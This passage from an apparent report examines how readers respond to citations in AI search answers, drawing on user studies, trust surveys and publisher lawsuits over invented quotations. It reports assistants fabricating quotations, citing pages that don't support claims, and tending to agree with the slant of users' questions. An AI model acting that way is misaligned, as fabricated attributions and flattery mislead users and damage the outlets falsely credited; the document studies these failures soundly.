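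Readers who click a citation don't necessarily check the claim either. In Li and Aral's trial, people who had links made 0.33 more clicks per answer than those without and spent 5.9 seconds longer on it. If every extra click opened a link, the extra time comes to about 18 seconds per link, which is enough to see whether a page exists but rarely enough to find a claim in it. People who had a bad link in their first answer, when they were spending the most time, trusted the answer about as much as the rest did.

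### Experts who opened the sources

People with both the knowledge and the time to check reacted more strongly. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 21 experts used Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat during recorded 90-minute video calls. All had or were studying for a doctorate, in subjects from medicine to meteorology. They first asked technical questions from their own fields, then questions about public controversies, such as whether zoos should exist, worded to either match or oppose their own opinion. They also put each question to Google, and said what they were thinking as they read.

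The researchers, who later built DeepTRACE partly from these questions, sorted the comments into 16 limitations. Each number is how many of the 21 participants raised that limitation, except for untrustworthy sources, where the paper gives the count out of 20.

| Part of the product | Limitations |
|---|---|
| Answer | Too little detail (21), one-sided (19), overconfident (16), simplistic (14) |
| Citations | Pages that don't support the claim (21), selective use of a page (19), missing citations (18), no reason given for choosing a source (15) |
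| Sources | Too few (19), more listed than cited (13), untrustworthy types (12), duplicate content (12) |
| Interface | No control over sources (17), no clarifying questions (17), extra work to verify answers (14), unfamiliar citation format (12) |

Every participant found a citation that did not support its statement. One noticed that an answer's claim about nutrients appeared nowhere in the cited article. Another could not find a statement on the cited page but recognised it as true, which a non-expert could not have done.

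Several people said they trusted an answer until they opened its sources. One said the confident writing had convinced them at first, but "when you look at the source, it's bad". Another admitted to a more common habit: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

Checking answers against their sources also took away much of the convenience. Some participants complained that it took longer than an ordinary search, and that they would rather have gone straight to the website.

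The experts opened about one source per question in the AI tools and 3.8 on Google. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust the AI tools' selection of sources. But part of the difference is that the AI tools displayed only 4.3 sources on average, while Google offers a much longer list. Opening fewer sources in the AI tools therefore doesn't necessarily mean the experts were less diligent.

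Participants also opened fewer sources in the AI tools when they agreed with the slant of the question, averaging 0.48 compared with 1.72 when they disagreed. (These figures come from the paper's table, because its text swaps two of them.) People are thus less likely to find a bad citation in an answer that tells them what they already believe. The assistants made this worse by tending to agree with the question, which 19 of the 21 participants complained about.

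Participants clicked more than they would in ordinary use, since the researchers encouraged them to explore the results and paid them $60. With 21 participants, the study is also too small to show how common each reaction is among the public. It is useful for its accounts of what happens when someone checks a citation. Ding and colleagues found that people who looked at a citation rated the answer lower, but this may be because doubtful people check more. The experts' comments show that a bad source can itself cause doubt.

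### Many readers are sceptical already

Just over a third of UK adults trust AI to produce accurate summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35, the BBC reported in October 2025. The figures come from *Trusted News*, an online survey of 2,000 people aged 16 to 75 that the BBC and Ipsos carried out in May 2025. The BBC concludes that many people wrongly assume AI summaries are accurate. That is fair for the third who trust them, but most adults did not express trust.

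Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* reports that half of UK adults believe AI will worsen online disinformation, and that 43 percent say they would be more likely to trust its use in news if someone had checked the output. Li and Aral report that people trust AI search less than ordinary search even when the text is identical. That finding is fragile because it disappeared in their reshuffling test, but the same test still showed that people were more willing to share answers they took for ordinary search results.

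Some users don't mind a degree of error. Reeves describes people who stop at an AI answer because it seems sufficient, and others who ask the assistant a follow-up question instead of opening a source. He presents this as harmful to publishers, but it can be sensible for a low-stakes question. Someone who wants to know roughly how long to boil an egg would gain little from reading three cited recipes. Relying on the answer is riskier when users can't tell which answers are unreliable, and assistants rarely express doubt when they are wrong.

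Few people used AI for news in 2025, though the share had doubled from 3 to 6 percent, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), which surveyed six countries. The institute's separate Digital News Report put the share at 7 percent of online news consumers and 15 percent of those under 25, according to an EBU press release republished by Library Learning Space.

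In the same release, the EBU's Jean Philip De Tender argues that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", which can put them off taking part in democracy. He may be right, but the broadcasters' audit didn't measure trust or voting, and the claim needs evidence from studies that follow people over time.

### What a false credit costs the outlet

When an assistant invents a quotation and credits it to a newspaper, some readers will blame the newspaper. In the BBC's survey, 36 percent of adults said AI providers should ensure the accuracy and quality of what AI produces, according to Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. Thirty-five percent instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The two groups can overlap.

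Some of this blame may be reasonable from the reader's point of view, because newspapers make mistakes and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the outlet or the assistant introduced the error. But the survey records what people say about responsibility in general, not how far their trust in the BBC falls after they read a false quotation credited to it. The BBC also has an interest in the result, as it does with its audits.

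A misquoted newspaper has few chances to correct readers' impression of what it said. Suppose that 10,000 people see an AI summary that misquotes a newspaper and links to three sources. At the rate Pew measured, about 100 of them would click a link in the summary. If they split evenly among the three sources, about 33 would reach the newspaper's article, where they could see the real words. The newspaper can correct its own articles, but it may not learn of the misquotation, because the assistant writes each answer separately.

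A misattributed answer is probably more convincing when it cites a source the reader trusts. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports on an AOP survey of 1,000 people, in which over 90 percent trusted an answer when they completely trusted the source it cited. This fell to about 25 percent for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10 percent for one they completely distrusted.

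Reeves concludes that good publishers make AI answers seem more reliable, which also helps the AOP argue that AI companies owe its members something in return. The survey shows only a correlation, which may partly reflect that some people are more trusting in general. If the conclusion is right, a false citation harms the most trusted outlets by using their reputation to make a claim believable and by exposing them to a share of the blame if the claim is wrong.

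### Lawsuits over false credit

Copyright law is poorly suited to invented quotations, because nobody copied them from the publisher. Some American publishers have therefore added trademark claims to their copyright lawsuits, arguing that an AI company has put their names on material they did not produce.

When The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, it alleged trademark dilution, which means weakening or tarnishing a well-known name. In one example from the complaint, Bing Chat listed 15 heart-healthy foods as if they came from a Times article, but the article did not mention 12 of them. Dow Jones and the New York Post made similar allegations against Perplexity in October 2024.

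In February 2025, a group of publishers that included The Guardian and The Atlantic sued the AI company Cohere, partly over invented articles published under their names. That November, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss their trademark claims but did not decide whether Cohere had broken the law. To win a false attribution claim, publishers typically have to show that the public is likely to be confused about where the material came from, so evidence about how readers interpret citations could matter in court.

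### How much trust a link deserves

A well-calibrated reader trusts a kind of statement about as often as it is right. By that standard, an unopened link should change the reader's trust very little. In the medical audit of AI Overviews, answers with sources were no more accurate than those without. The 0.09-point rise in trust in Li and Aral's trial is therefore a small mistake, if it is one at all.

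Opening the link gives better information. In a made-up example, an assistant makes 1,000 cited statements, of which 800 are true. The cited pages support three quarters of the true statements and one quarter of the false ones.

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page supports the statement | 600 | 50 | 92% |
| The page doesn't support it | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| All statements | 800 | 200 | 80% |

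A reader who finds that the cited source supports a statement can raise their confidence in it from 80 to 92 percent. If the source doesn't support it, they should lower their confidence to 57 percent and look for another source, but shouldn't conclude that the statement is false. If support and truth are less closely related than these figures assume, as the medical results suggest they may be, both figures move towards 80 percent and checking is less informative.

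Readers can't open every link, so it makes sense to check the statements where an error would do the most harm, such as a drug dose, a voting deadline or a quotation they intend to repeat. For facts that change, such as who holds an office, it also helps to check the date of the page. The style of an answer is a poor guide to what needs checking, because the correlation the Stanford study found between usefulness and imprecise citations is too weak to rely on.

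The experts' behaviour also suggests that readers should check answers they agree with as carefully as those they don't. On contested questions, it helps to ask the assistant to argue the other side.

When an answer attributes an opinion to an outlet, the reader should check who expressed it as well as whether the words appear in the source, because the outlet may only have reported someone else's view.
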